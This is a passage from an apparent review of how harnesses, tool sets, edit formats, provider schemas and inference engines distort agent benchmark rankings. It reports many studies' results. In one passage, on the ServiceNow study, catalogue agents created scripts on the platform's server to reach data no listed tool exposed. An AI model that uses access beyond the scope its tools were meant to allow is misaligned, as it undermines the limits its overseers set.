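The patch format was the worst for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's 46.2%. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% with hashline, and the higher score was about 10 points below Gemini 3 Flash's. The weakest models gained the most from changing formats.

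A benchmark that gave every model the patch tool would have full tooling parity, but Grok Code Fast 1 would appear almost unable to fix bugs. This is the most direct evidence from the experiments discussed here that a shared command can distort the gaps between models.

The effect on an ordinary benchmark would probably be smaller. Each of Bölük's tasks is one mechanical edit, so a failed edit usually means a failed task, whereas an agent on SWE-bench spends much of its time searching, reading and testing. Models with a shell can also work around a bad editor, as Claude Opus 5 did when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools. Bölük designed the winning tool and maintains the harness that contains it, so a replication would be useful, though his code and the reports on every run are public.

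### Native against neutral harnesses

If training ties leading models closely to their developers' tools, those models should do clearly worse in another developer's harness. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this on 80 private programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent software, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex, and both also ran in deepagents, a harness that belongs to neither company. Each model attempted every task twice in each of its two harnesses.

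| Tasks solved (%) | Native harness | Neutral harness | Native minus neutral, with 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8 | 50.0 | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 54.4 | +1.25 (−4.4 to +6.9) |

GPT-5.5 leads by about 7 points in the native harnesses and 4 in the neutral one, so D is 2.5 points. Arjmandi's test found no significant difference between the two vendors (p = 0.60), but this is limited reassurance. If the errors in the two rows are independent, the 95% interval for D runs from about −8 to +13 points, and a change of 10 points would matter on any leaderboard.

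The average for Opus also combines two opposite results. Opus scored 9.0 points lower with the native harness than with the neutral one on 61 tasks from real software projects, but 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Randomly shuffling the task labels very rarely produced a contrast this large (p = 0.003). But Arjmandi chose to divide the tasks this way after seeing the results, and rightly presents the pattern as one for somebody else to test.

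If the pattern is real, it affects how the models rank. On the project tasks, Opus leads GPT-5.5 by 6.5 points in the neutral harness but trails it by 4.1 when each model runs in its native harness. Opus does worse here with Anthropic's software, though advocates of native tools would expect it to do better.

The time limit also affected the comparison. Opus reached the 20-minute cap in 32 of its 160 neutral attempts and in one native attempt. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed at the cutoff, and 11 of the 32 passed. If timeouts had counted as failures, as an earlier design document proposed, Opus would have scored 43.1% in the neutral harness, and the native harness would have been 5.6 points ahead instead of 1.25 behind.

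Other comparisons also show no consistent advantage for models using their native harnesses. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), where models try to improve another agent's harness, native harnesses beat OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons and beat mini-SWE-agent in 6 of 20. Which harness did better depended mostly on the task.

*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office work in simulated services, found large differences at first. Compared with the general assistant OpenClaw, native harnesses raised the success rate by 2 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 for GPT-5.4. Switching harnesses changed the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini by 27 points. When the agents also received written guidance about the services and a general prompt, the gains were 2, 5, 1 and 6 points, in the same order. Much of the apparent poor fit between model and harness was probably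 missing information, which an evaluator can supply to every model.

### Many models in the same harnesses

A larger grid shows how often a harness affects one model differently from the others. *PLE* (2026), a set of 85 engineering tasks, gives average scores over three runs for eight models in seven harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, OpenHands, Pi, Hermes and Google's Antigravity.

| Model | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Spread (points) |
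|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.3 (Pi) | 50.6 (Claude Code) | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 42.2 (OpenHands) | 45.2 (Antigravity) | 3.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.1 (OpenHands) | 43.2 (Claude Code) | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.8 (Codex) | 42.6 (Antigravity) | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 32.8 (Hermes) | 34.9 (Claude Code) | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.8 (Hermes) | 28.2 (Claude Code) | 10.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22.3 (Claude Code) | 25.3 (Codex) | 3.0 |
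| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3 (OpenCode) | 14.2 (Hermes) | 0.9 |

Opus 5.5 comes first in all seven harnesses. For six of the eight models, scores vary by less than 4 points across harnesses, which could be mostly noise with so few tasks. The results again show little sign that models do better in their own developer's harness. The two newer Gemini models do best in Anthropic's Claude Code, and two Claude models do best in Google's Antigravity.

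The exceptions are Gemini 4 Argon in OpenHands, where it scores 7.3 points below its next-lowest result, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Hermes, where the gap is 8.2 points. Argon beats Opus 5 by 2.4 points in Claude Code but trails it by 10.8 in OpenHands, where it falls behind Fable 5 too. It is unclear from the scores alone whether the model handles these tools badly or the connection between them has a fault. Either way, an evaluator who chose OpenHands as the shared harness would have ranked Argon fifth of the eight models, although it comes third or fourth in each of the other six harnesses.

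*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) uses a formal test for this kind of unevenness. Five models answered general-assistant questions three times each in three harnesses. The first is a ReAct loop, the second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third writes a complete plan before acting. The table covers the 86 harder questions and excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface.

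| Correct answers (%) | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |

A different model leads in each column, but Opus leads the second only if the faulty attempts are left out. If they count as wrong answers, Opus falls to 69.8% and GPT-5.5 leads.

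Starace tested whether the harnesses affect all models alike by fitting two statistical models of the chance of a correct answer. In the first, each harness multiplies every model's odds of success by the same factor. The second also has a term for each pairing of model and harness, which adds (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 8 free terms. If the pairings didn't matter, the chi-squared statistic for the improvement in fit would average about 8. It was 82.95, which is far too large to be due to chance.

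Measuring a harness's effect in odds of success rather than percentage points makes a test less likely to mistake a high-scoring model's lack of room to improve for a poor fit with the harness. If a harness doubles the odds for two models, one rises from 50% to 67% and the other from 90% to only 95%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 28, even though the harness has helped both equally in terms of odds. A change in the models' ranking shows up on either scale.

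Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. That held for Claude models on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus's score varied by 28 points across harnesses, slightly more than Haiku's.

This is solid evidence that models and harnesses interact, but much of the interaction doesn't come from the commands. The second and third harnesses have identical tools, yet Haiku loses 26 points between them while Gemini gains 11. The ReAct harness differs in both its tools (it has a browser in place of web search and no text editor) and its loop, so its scores can't separate the effects of the two.

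Small tests can exaggerate changes in ranking. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also ran models in the four harnesses that come with tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark. One model's average reward varied by up to 0.267 between harnesses, and the ranking changed. But they used only 15 tasks, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks, and rerunning the test with nothing changed shifted the average reward by 0.133, or two tasks.

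### Which models are at risk, and how to check

The worry is best supported for small open models that have learned mainly from recorded runs in one harness. For these, changing the harness can shift the gaps between models by 20 points and reverse their ranking. The worry is also well supported for models that must use an edit format they haven't practised, especially if the tasks are mostly edits. For leading general-purpose models, shared tools usually raise or lower scores by a few points and don't consistently favour the company whose harness is used. A model still occasionally fits a harness poorly, as with Gemini 4 Argon in OpenHands, Inkling in Pi and Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode, and nobody could have predicted these cases from the models' overall strength.

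A designer can look for such misfits before adopting a command set:

1. Build two or three versions of one harness that differ only in their tools, for example a shell alone, a shell with a replacement editor, and a shell with a patch tool. The prompt, loop and limits stay the same.
2. Choose practice tasks that won't count towards the ranking, and at least one model from each developer, including weak and heavily fine-tuned ones.
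3. Run a few dozen tasks and count rejected calls and failed edits for every model. A failure rate like Grok 4's would be obvious almost at once. Turning on strict schemas or rewriting an error message for everyone may fix the problem.
4. Run the full grid several times and calculate D for each pair of models. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) offers a template. It compares statistical models with and without interaction terms, as Starace does, and obtains intervals for paired differences by resampling the tasks 2,000 times, always keeping all the results on one task together.
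5. Compare the interval for each D with a margin fixed in advance, such as 5 points. The set passes if every interval lies inside the margin. A non-significant result isn't enough, as Arjmandi's wide interval shows.

If two runs of one agent disagree on a share d of n tasks, and each cell of the grid has r runs, luck alone gives D a 95% interval of about

± 1.96 × √(2d / (n × r)).

With a flip rate of 14%, 200 tasks and three runs, the interval is ±4.2 points. Testing two models with two command sets then takes 2,400 attempts. This interval is just narrow enough to confirm that D is within a margin of 5 points, if the measured D is close to zero. Resampling the tasks will usually give a wider interval, because it also allows for the chance that other tasks would have suited the tools differently.

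When a model fails the test, the designer can replace the tool that caused the failure, for every model. Willison (2026), discussing Ronacher's case, asks whether harnesses should instead carry several edit tools and use the one that works best with each model. Picking the tool for each model would break parity, but the designer could offer every model all the editors without breaking it. If neither remedy works, the designer should publish D with the ranking, because a 3-point lead means little when a different editor could have moved the gap by 5 points.

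## Which commands should everyone get?

People who accept tooling parity still disagree about whether the shared command set should be a bare shell, a list of functions that each do one job, or some way for the model to write code that calls a service. The choice affects which models score well and determines which tasks any model can finish.

### Commands made for a language model

In 2024 the evidence favoured purpose-built commands. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that ordinary shells suit people better than they suit language models. They gave GPT-4 Turbo special commands for searching a project, viewing a file 100 lines at a time and replacing a range of lines. The editing command rejected any change that introduced a syntax error. The model solved 18.0% of 300 SWE-bench tasks with these commands, compared with 11.0% in a plain shell. The researchers then changed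 one part at a time.

| Version | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| All the special commands | 18.0 |
| Editor without the syntax check | 15.0 |
| No editor | 10.3 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0 |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| Plain shell | 11.0 |

A badly designed command can be worse than none. When the search command showed one match at a time, the model tended to page through all of them and use up its budget. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so some of the smaller drops may be noise, but the editor clearly helped.

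These results come from a model that failed more than 80% of its tasks. The same group later built mini-SWE-agent without the special commands, and the strongest models now do very well without them.

### A full set or a bare shell

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models inside one harness. The full set of tools had a shell, a tool for fetching web pages, and six tools for reading, writing, editing, listing, finding and searching files. The reduced set kept only the shell and the harness's own tools for planning and recalling old output.

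| Tasks solved (%) | SWE-bench Verified, full set | SWE-bench Verified, shell | Terminal-Bench 2.1, full set | Terminal-Bench 2.1, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

Within the Nemotron family, smaller models benefit more from the extra tools. Without them, the smallest model loses more than half its score and the middle one loses a little. The largest model gains 3.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a statistically significant difference, at less than half the cost.

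Mistral doesn't fit this pattern. It has the highest score on SWE-bench Verified with the full set but loses 23.2 points with the shell alone, so weak models aren't the only ones that need the tools. Fan and colleagues conclude that the tools help models with weak shell skills. This conclusion is nearly circular, because the main evidence of weak shell skills is that the models do badly with a shell. The one independent sign is how often Mistral used the shell when it had every tool available. The shell made up 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench, where it scores higher without the other tools, but only 40% on SWE-bench Verified.

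The choice of commands would decide whether Mistral or the largest Nemotron ranks higher on a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Mistral leads by 2.8 points with the full set and trails by 24.0 with the shell, so D, the change in the gap between the two models, is 26.8 points. On Terminal-Bench, the gap changes by only 1.1 points.

In the logs, the shell-only attempts failed in different ways. The smallest Nemotron kept calling tools that the harness no longer offered, and 66% of its shell-only attempts on Terminal-Bench ended after such a call. Mistral ended 32.8% of its shell-only attempts on SWE-bench Verified without editing a file, compared with 1.2% when it had the full set of tools. The experiment also changes more than the list of tools, because a model with only the shell loses the safeguards built into the file tools. Those tools block edits to files the model hasn't read and check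 Python files for errors after an edit.

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tried harder to keep the models' abilities the same. They gave three models six tool designs and ran each combination ten times on 65 bug-fixing tasks, for 11,700 attempts in all. One design was a bare shell, another added small tools for searching, viewing and editing, and a third accepted only Python code. Each model's average solve rate was similar across the six designs.

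The choice of tools affected reliability in a way the averages did not show. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models, the estimated chance of passing a task nine times out of nine rose from 2.0% with the shell to 9.4% with the small tools, equivalent to going from about one task to six. The two stronger models gained 1.4 and 3.1 percentage points. A benchmark that counts a task only if the model passes every attempt will therefore be more sensitive to the choice of tools than one that reports averages.

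Whether a strong model benefits from extra tools can also depend on the rest of the harness. In one harness tested in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026), special search commands helped a 4-billion-parameter model find the code it needed to change, raising its accuracy by 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 32-billion-parameter model already searched well in that harness, so it gained only 0.007, which could be chance. In a second harness, built around a shell, the same kind of commands helped both models, by 0.128 and 0.102.

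### Operations that nobody can perform

A narrow command set can make a task impossible for every model. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, found many such cases among 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow (the researchers' own employer), GitLab and ERPNext. They compared four kinds of agent:

- The catalogue agent picked from a fixed list of tools. Open-source servers published the lists using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to services. The lists had 83 tools for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and 7 for ERPNext.
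- The browser agent clicked and typed on the platforms' web pages.
- The terminal agent had a shell and a file system, and sent requests to each platform's API, the interface that the platform offers to other programs.
- The single-tool agent had one function, "api_call", which sent any request the model wrote to the same API. It had no shell and no files.

The table shows results for the two models that ran as all four.

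| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6: tasks solved (%) | Cost per task ($) | Claude Opus 4.6: tasks solved (%) | Cost per task ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 32.9 | 0.51 | 39.2 | 0.58 |
| Browser | 72.2 | 3.29 | 79.9 | 3.97 |
| Terminal | 72.7 | 0.56 | 78.7 | 1.22 |
| Single tool | 73.5 | 0.15 | 79.2 | 0.25 |

ERPNext's server had tools for creating, reading and updating records but none for deleting them, which ruled out all ten deletion tasks. The published scores imply that none of the four models tested with the catalogue solved any of the ten. ServiceNow's server had larger gaps, which affected 210 of 330 tasks. In a task to order an iPad, for example, the catalogue agent found the right item but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead and failed.

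Even so, judging by the scores, each model solved between 9 and 17 of those 210 tasks. In some cases the agent used one of its tools to create a script that ran on ServiceNow's own server and reached data that no listed tool exposed, so a short list of tools may allow far more than its designer intended.

Missing operations explain only about half of the catalogue agent's gap with the terminal agent. On the 444 tasks that every kind of agent could in principle do, Sonnet solved 51.6% with the catalogue and 72.7% with the terminal. Bechard and colleagues attribute much of this remaining gap to tools that let the model set only a few of the fields a platform accepts. For example, an agent with a tool for creating incident reports still fails if the task requires a field that the tool leaves out.

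The single generic tool removed the deficit for both models. The terminal agent's advantage on these tasks therefore came mostly from its freedom to send any request, rather than from the shell. Larger jobs might benefit more from a shell, because a script can update dozens of records in one call, while the single-tool agent needs a separate call for each.

The researchers used the MCP servers without changing them, so the results are evidence against these particular catalogues, not against lists of functions in general. Terminal agents also failed all ten ServiceNow tasks that asked an administrator to act as another user, which depends on browser cookies. Browser agents solved 95% of these tasks on average.

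### The same operation as a function or a command

The enterprise study changes what agents can do as well as how they ask for it. Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP vs. CLI*, a study from Scale AI, kept the operations the same by generating a shell command from every MCP tool. They set 50 long tasks in two simulated businesses, one with about 2,000 records and the other with more than 30,000. Each model worked under four conditions:

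- MCP tools only.
- Shell commands only.
- Both, with the model free to choose.
- A planned split, with shell commands for broad searches and MCP tools for precise lookups and changes.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 17.7% of the tasks in the larger business with commands and 8.5% with MCP tools. In the smaller business, it solved 7.3% with commands and 11.8% with MCP tools. If the tasks divide evenly between the businesses, each percentage is based on about 100 runs, and the 9.2-point difference in the larger business is only about two standard errors.

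The newer Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did about equally well under all four conditions. Hou and colleagues think this is because better models make fewer of the mistakes that commands help prevent. When GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning, switching from MCP tools to commands reduced its rate of badly constructed queries from 36% to 23%. With reasoning on, the rate was 16% even with MCP tools.

The choice of interface could change which of two closely matched models ranks first, even among the newest models. The published costs per run and per solved task imply that Opus 4.8 solved about 15% of tasks with MCP tools, compared with 14% for GPT-5.5, but that GPT-5.5 led by about 16% to 14% with commands. These gaps are small enough to be noise. The two models also ran in different harnesses, so this study can't separate differences in ability from the effects of the harness.

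Smaller models can be far more sensitive to how actions are offered. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) offered identical actions as MCP tools or as commands in three simulated environments. The same software checked and executed the actions either way. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% with commands and 20.1% with MCP tools, while Qwen3-8B scored 44.8% and 35.1%. The larger model therefore scored 11.9 points higher than the smaller one with commands, but 15.0 points lower with MCP tools.

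Neither format suits a given model in every environment. Qwen3-14B scored 4.9 points higher with MCP tools in a simulated online shop. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 10.5 points from MCP tools in ALFWorld, but its scores in the other two environments changed by less than 3 points.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) mainly compared costs. Its agents had one task on GitHub: find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied change, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The agents used either GitHub's 44 MCP tools or its command-line program. In the five harnesses that supported both, 3 of 19 runs failed with each interface.

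In 13 matched pairs, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Most of these ratios were within the range that rerunning the same setup could produce. Switching harnesses changed the typical token count by a factor of up to 20.

This study also shows that it is hard to make agents use the tools being tested. In an earlier trial with MCP tools attached, only 6 of 21 runs used them exclusively, and another 6 did the whole job through the shell. Instructions in the prompt made little difference, but Alier Forment and colleagues had more success when they removed the login details that the other route needed. In another case, a configuration error left the MCP server without a valid login. The model saw a full list of tools, but every call failed, and the result looked like an ordinary failed attempt. With a valid login, the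 agent finished the job three times out of three.

### Code or calls, 511 tools or 30

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, varies how a model calls its tools separately from how many tools it has. In its 258 scenarios, a simulated user sends pictures and asks for something to be done in simulated phone apps, such as filling a shopping cart with the right quantities of the products shown. In code mode, the model writes Python programs that call the tools. In tool mode, it makes structured calls, though one of the available tools also runs Python.

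Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.7 points higher in code mode than in tool mode, and Qwen 3.5-397B scored 6.6 points higher. GPT-5.4 gained only 1.2 points, and Kimi 2.6 did better in tool mode. Repeated runs had a standard deviation below 1.3 points, so the two large differences are probably real. They also matter for rankings. Kimi leads Sonnet by 7.8 points in code mode, and its lead in tool mode should be more than 15 points, since switching to tool mode helps Kimi and hurts Sonnet.

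The researchers also regrouped the 511 tools into versions with 276, 165 and 30 tools, all offering the same operations. Success rates varied little and showed no clear trend. With 30 tools instead of 511, GPT-5.4's average number of steps fell from 27.8 to 23.3, while Qwen's rose from 50.4 to 61.4. A tight limit on steps could therefore favour one of them.

A very large tool set also tests how well a model can find the tools it needs. The schemas for 511 tools would be too much for a prompt, so the models had to search for them. The three strongest models found 87 to 88% of the expected tools, and GLM 4.6V found about 70%.

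A tool set's coverage seems to matter more than its size. In the enterprise study, Sonnet scored 12 points lower with ERPNext's seven general-purpose tools than with a terminal, and 62 points lower with ServiceNow's 83 narrow tools.

### Choosing a set that can tell models apart

Tasks that every model fails, or that every model passes, say nothing about which model is better. Suppose a command set makes a share u of the tasks impossible for everyone and a share v so easy that everyone passes. Then, apart from chance,

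gap on the whole benchmark = (1 − u − v) × gap on the remaining tasks.

If all 210 affected ServiceNow tasks had been impossible, u would be 0.64, and a 10-point gap on the other tasks would shrink to 3.6 points overall. The benchmark would separate models no better than one with 120 tasks. Real score gaps shrink in a similar way. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats the much smaller Qwen-3.6-27B by 23.0 points across the three platforms when both have a terminal, but by only 5.2 points when both have the catalogue. Both comparisons have tooling parity, but an evaluator who saw only the catalogue scores would badly underestimate Gemini's lead.

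Rich command sets can cause the opposite problem by doing the difficult part of the work, as the original harness did in the benchmark on collecting trade records. A less extreme example is a search tool that returns exactly the right lines of code, so an evaluator learns little about how well models search. That may be fine for a benchmark about repairing code, but not for one about exploring an unfamiliar project.

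A bare shell avoids giving away the answer, but it also tests how well a model knows the shell. This is reasonable on Terminal-Bench, which is meant to test terminal work, but harder to defend on SWE-bench Verified. Mistral solves 68.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with file tools, so its many shell-only attempts that end without an edit reflect its handling of the shell more than its ability to fix bugs.

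A designer can check for impossible tasks before testing any models. Ma, Feng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's expected result and a list of the tools it should need, then checked whether the model could reach that result. Human reviewers also examined the attempts. The team corrected about 50 of the 300 candidate scenarios and discarded 42. A check like this would have exposed ERPNext's missing delete operation. The designer can also find tasks that the tools make too easy by running a simple script or a very weak model through the same harness.

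For coding benchmarks, a shell with a few general file tools looks like the safest default. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, one model scored 23.2 points lower with only the shell than with the full set, while no model scored more than 6.7 points lower with the full set than with only the shell. For work on business platforms, a generic request tool is a better starting point than a long catalogue of tools, unless the designer can make the catalogue complete.

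Offering every available interface won't reliably suit every model. When Hou and colleagues gave models both MCP tools and commands, the models almost always used the MCP tools, even where commands might have helped. A designer who can run the benchmark a second time should instead publish shell-only scores beside the main ones, so that readers can see when a model's rank depends on the editor, as Mistral's does.

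## Can the same commands be delivered under the same conditions?

An evaluator usually has to send the chosen command set to the models through several companies' interfaces, and each interface slightly changes both the request and the model's call. The engines, machines, web pages and limits may also differ, so two models with the same list of tools can still take different tests.

### One editing tool, three providers

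For example, a tool called "edit_file" might require the model to supply a path, the old text and the new text. The model can also set an optional fourth parameter, "replace_all", to change every match instead of just one.

OpenAI's strict mode forces calls to fit the schema and include every parameter. The schema must list "replace_all" as required, although the designer can allow the model to fill it with "null". In Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, an optional parameter can stay optional. Both strict modes require the schema to include `"additionalProperties": false`, which forbids any field the designer hasn't listed.

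Google's Gemini interface rejects that line. According to LangChain, a software library that connects programs to models, one such line makes the whole request fail, including any other tools in it. LangChain therefore deletes the line before sending a schema to Gemini, with a warning that the model may then add undeclared fields.

| Provider | The optional "replace_all" | The line that forbids extra fields |
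|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, strict mode | The model must always write it, if only as "null" | Compulsory |
| Anthropic, strict mode | The model may leave it out | Compulsory |
| Google Gemini | The model may leave it out | The request fails |

A strong model can easily write "null", so these differences alone probably don't change scores much. Enforcement matters more, because strict mode eliminated the invented fields that Ronacher found in some Claude models' edits.

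Other restrictions can disable a tool or block a request. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives limits of 20 strict tools, 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that accept more than one type. A parameter that accepts either a value or "null" counts towards the 16. A harness with 17 optional parameters therefore works if the designer leaves them optional, but the request fails if the designer follows OpenAI's convention and makes them accept "null" instead. If a tool takes a free-form "options" object, whose keys the designer can't list in advance, Claude's strict mode accepts the schema. However, the model can only send an empty object, so the tool is still listed but its options don't work.

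Cohere, another model developer, rejects strict tools that have only optional parameters. Some limits are undocumented. *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post by Arun_Mani, describes a schema that the Gemini interface refused as too complex, although OpenAI's models and Grok accepted it. Google's open-weight Gemma handled the schema on the user's own computer but not through Google's interface. This is one user's report, but it fits the pattern that a model's host can reject a tool the model could have used.

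Evaluators can easily overlook default settings. If they don't specify strict mode, OpenAI's newer interface, Responses, turns it on if possible, while the older one, Chat Completions, leaves it off. GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through Responses. An evaluator who ran GPT-5.6 through Chat Completions and Astra through Responses could therefore give the two models different enforcement of the same schema.

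Zhu and colleagues recommend fixing and disclosing the translation rules, the validation settings and the parser versions. For "edit_file", the simplest fix is to make "replace_all" a required true-or-false field. The designer can then switch strict mode off everywhere and let the harness check every call and return the same error message. On Responses, this requires setting strict mode to false explicitly. The drawback is that models will make some malformed calls that strict mode would prevent in real use.

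Even this doesn't give every model the same text. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's API builds a special system prompt when a request includes tools, while OpenAI inserts the schemas in its own syntax.

### When the request never reaches the model

Open-weight models have no single official interface, so the evaluator chooses an engine to run them. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same tool request to small models through four popular engines. In the table, "text" means the engine returned a reply without a structured call, even if the model had written out a call in the reply's text.

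| Model | Ollama | llama.cpp | vLLM, default settings | SGLang, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | Text | Text | Refused | Text |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Structured call | Structured call | Not tested | Not tested |
| Phi-3 | Refused | Text | Refused | Text |
| Gemma-3 270M | Refused | Text | Not tested | Not tested |

Ollama checks each model's template for tool support before running the model, and returns an error if the template doesn't list it. The harness in this study retried, then recorded "Failed to get response after multiple retries" as if the model had written it. Counting valid tool calls would have given Phi-3 and Gemma-3 a score of 0%, although neither model had received the request.

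One way to treat all models alike is to describe the tools in plain text and parse every reply with the same parser, instead of using each engine's tool features. Tang and Zheng tried this on a task that takes several tool calls, with eight attempts per model. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the average share of valid calls rose from 59% with Ollama's ordinary tool request to 91% with the text method. For Llama-3.2, which can produce structured calls, it fell from 60% to 44%. The gap between the two models grew from about one point to 47.

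Eight attempts are very few, and a valid call doesn't mean the model solved the task. Llama-3.2 also produced valid calls with the text method in all six attempts at a simpler coding test, so the method doesn't always hurt it. Combining the ordinary tool request with written instructions worked better on the first task, raising Llama-3.2 to 82% and Qwen 7B to 89%.

Forcing the models to write valid calls created another problem. Each of the nine local models produced a single valid call in all eight trials, but the weaker ones could no longer stop, because every reply had to be a call. One attempt reached 869 turns before the researchers ended it.

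A single long attempt can distort an average taken over pooled turns. The smallest Qwen model had a valid-call rate of 85% when the researchers pooled its turns, but 34% when they weighted each attempt equally. Most of the pooled turns came from one attempt that repeated valid calls for 41 turns.

Tang and Zheng recommend holding the interface fixed for model comparisons and logging refused requests separately from the model's own failures. The logging advice is plainly right. Their Llama-3.2 result is a reason for caution about fixing the interface, because a model may handle the chosen interface badly.

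### Reasoning between tool calls

Many models reason before they call a tool, and a harness can keep or discard that reasoning before the next turn. For example, an agent might read three files, conclude that the bug must be in the code that checks expiry dates, and call a tool to open auth.ts. If the harness keeps the reasoning, the model can continue from that conclusion. Otherwise, it has only the call and its output, and may have to work out again where the bug is.

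OpenAI tells programmers who use its reasoning models that they must send the model's reasoning back along with the tool's output. It gives no figure for how much performance drops if they don't. The drop probably depends on the task, since an agent that has to remember which explanations it has ruled out needs its earlier reasoning more than one whose next step is obvious from the files.

A shared harness can accidentally put some models at a disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues point out that some harnesses store actions, results and errors in separate fields, while others flatten everything into a chat history. A harness that stores only visible messages would drop every model's hidden reasoning. Although this treats all models the same, it would do more harm to a model that plans in its hidden reasoning than to one that writes its plan in the visible reply.

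It is safer to follow each developer's own rule for passing reasoning back than to add a "reasoning" field to every tool so that each model's thoughts appear in the shared history. Anthropic warns that asking for step-by-step reasoning in a structured field may make Claude refuse the request, and suggests asking for a short explanation. Following the developers' rules makes the code differ between models, but every model keeps its reasoning. An evaluator can measure how much this helps by running one model on a few dozen practice tasks with the reasoning kept and with it dropped.

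### Engines and hosts

An engine can also change a model's answers when no tools are involved. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models in five engines and a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers library. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and set the temperature to zero. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama.

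Hidden defaults explain much of the difference. Ollama added a marker at the start of a prompt the researchers had already prepared in full, and it applied a penalty for repetition. Removing the marker raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.4 points, and removing the penalty raised it by 11.7. These gains add up to more than the gap, so their effects must overlap. The penalty could be even worse for an agent that has to copy lines of code exactly, but Pape and colleagues didn't test agents.

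Even with the defaults corrected, the engines add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Changing one engine optimisation at a time moved scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, by up to 3.5 points. None of these optimisations consistently raised or lowered scores.

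Using a commercial host adds uncertainty. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight models label sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts. At temperature zero, only 26% to 92% of the sentences, depending on the model, got the same label every time. On the researchers' own hardware, every sentence did.

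Choosing one host wouldn't have solved the problem, since for five of the eight models most of the variation occurred within individual hosts. Traffic may be part of the reason. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a model's answers can change with the number of requests the computer processes together and with the number and type of its GPUs, none of which a customer can control.

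An evaluator can run every open-weight model on the same machines and the same version of one inference engine, after checking the engine's default settings. For closed models, the evaluator has to accept whatever the developer or its cloud partners run. Any comparison between an open and a closed model therefore includes a difference in serving that the evaluator cannot remove.

### Live search and frozen documents

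Two models can have the same search tool and still get different evidence. Zhu and colleagues compare BrowseComp, a test for agents that browse the web, with BrowseComp-Plus. BrowseComp has no fixed set of documents, so the result depends on the search service and the state of the web on the day. BrowseComp-Plus supplies a fixed collection of verified documents. A third benchmark, BFCL V4, gives every model the same functions for searching and fetching pages, but the pages can still change.

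A page can disappear from the live web between one model's test and the next, or a new page can reveal an answer. Both models can find the same documents if the evaluator gives them the same frozen collection and the same search program.

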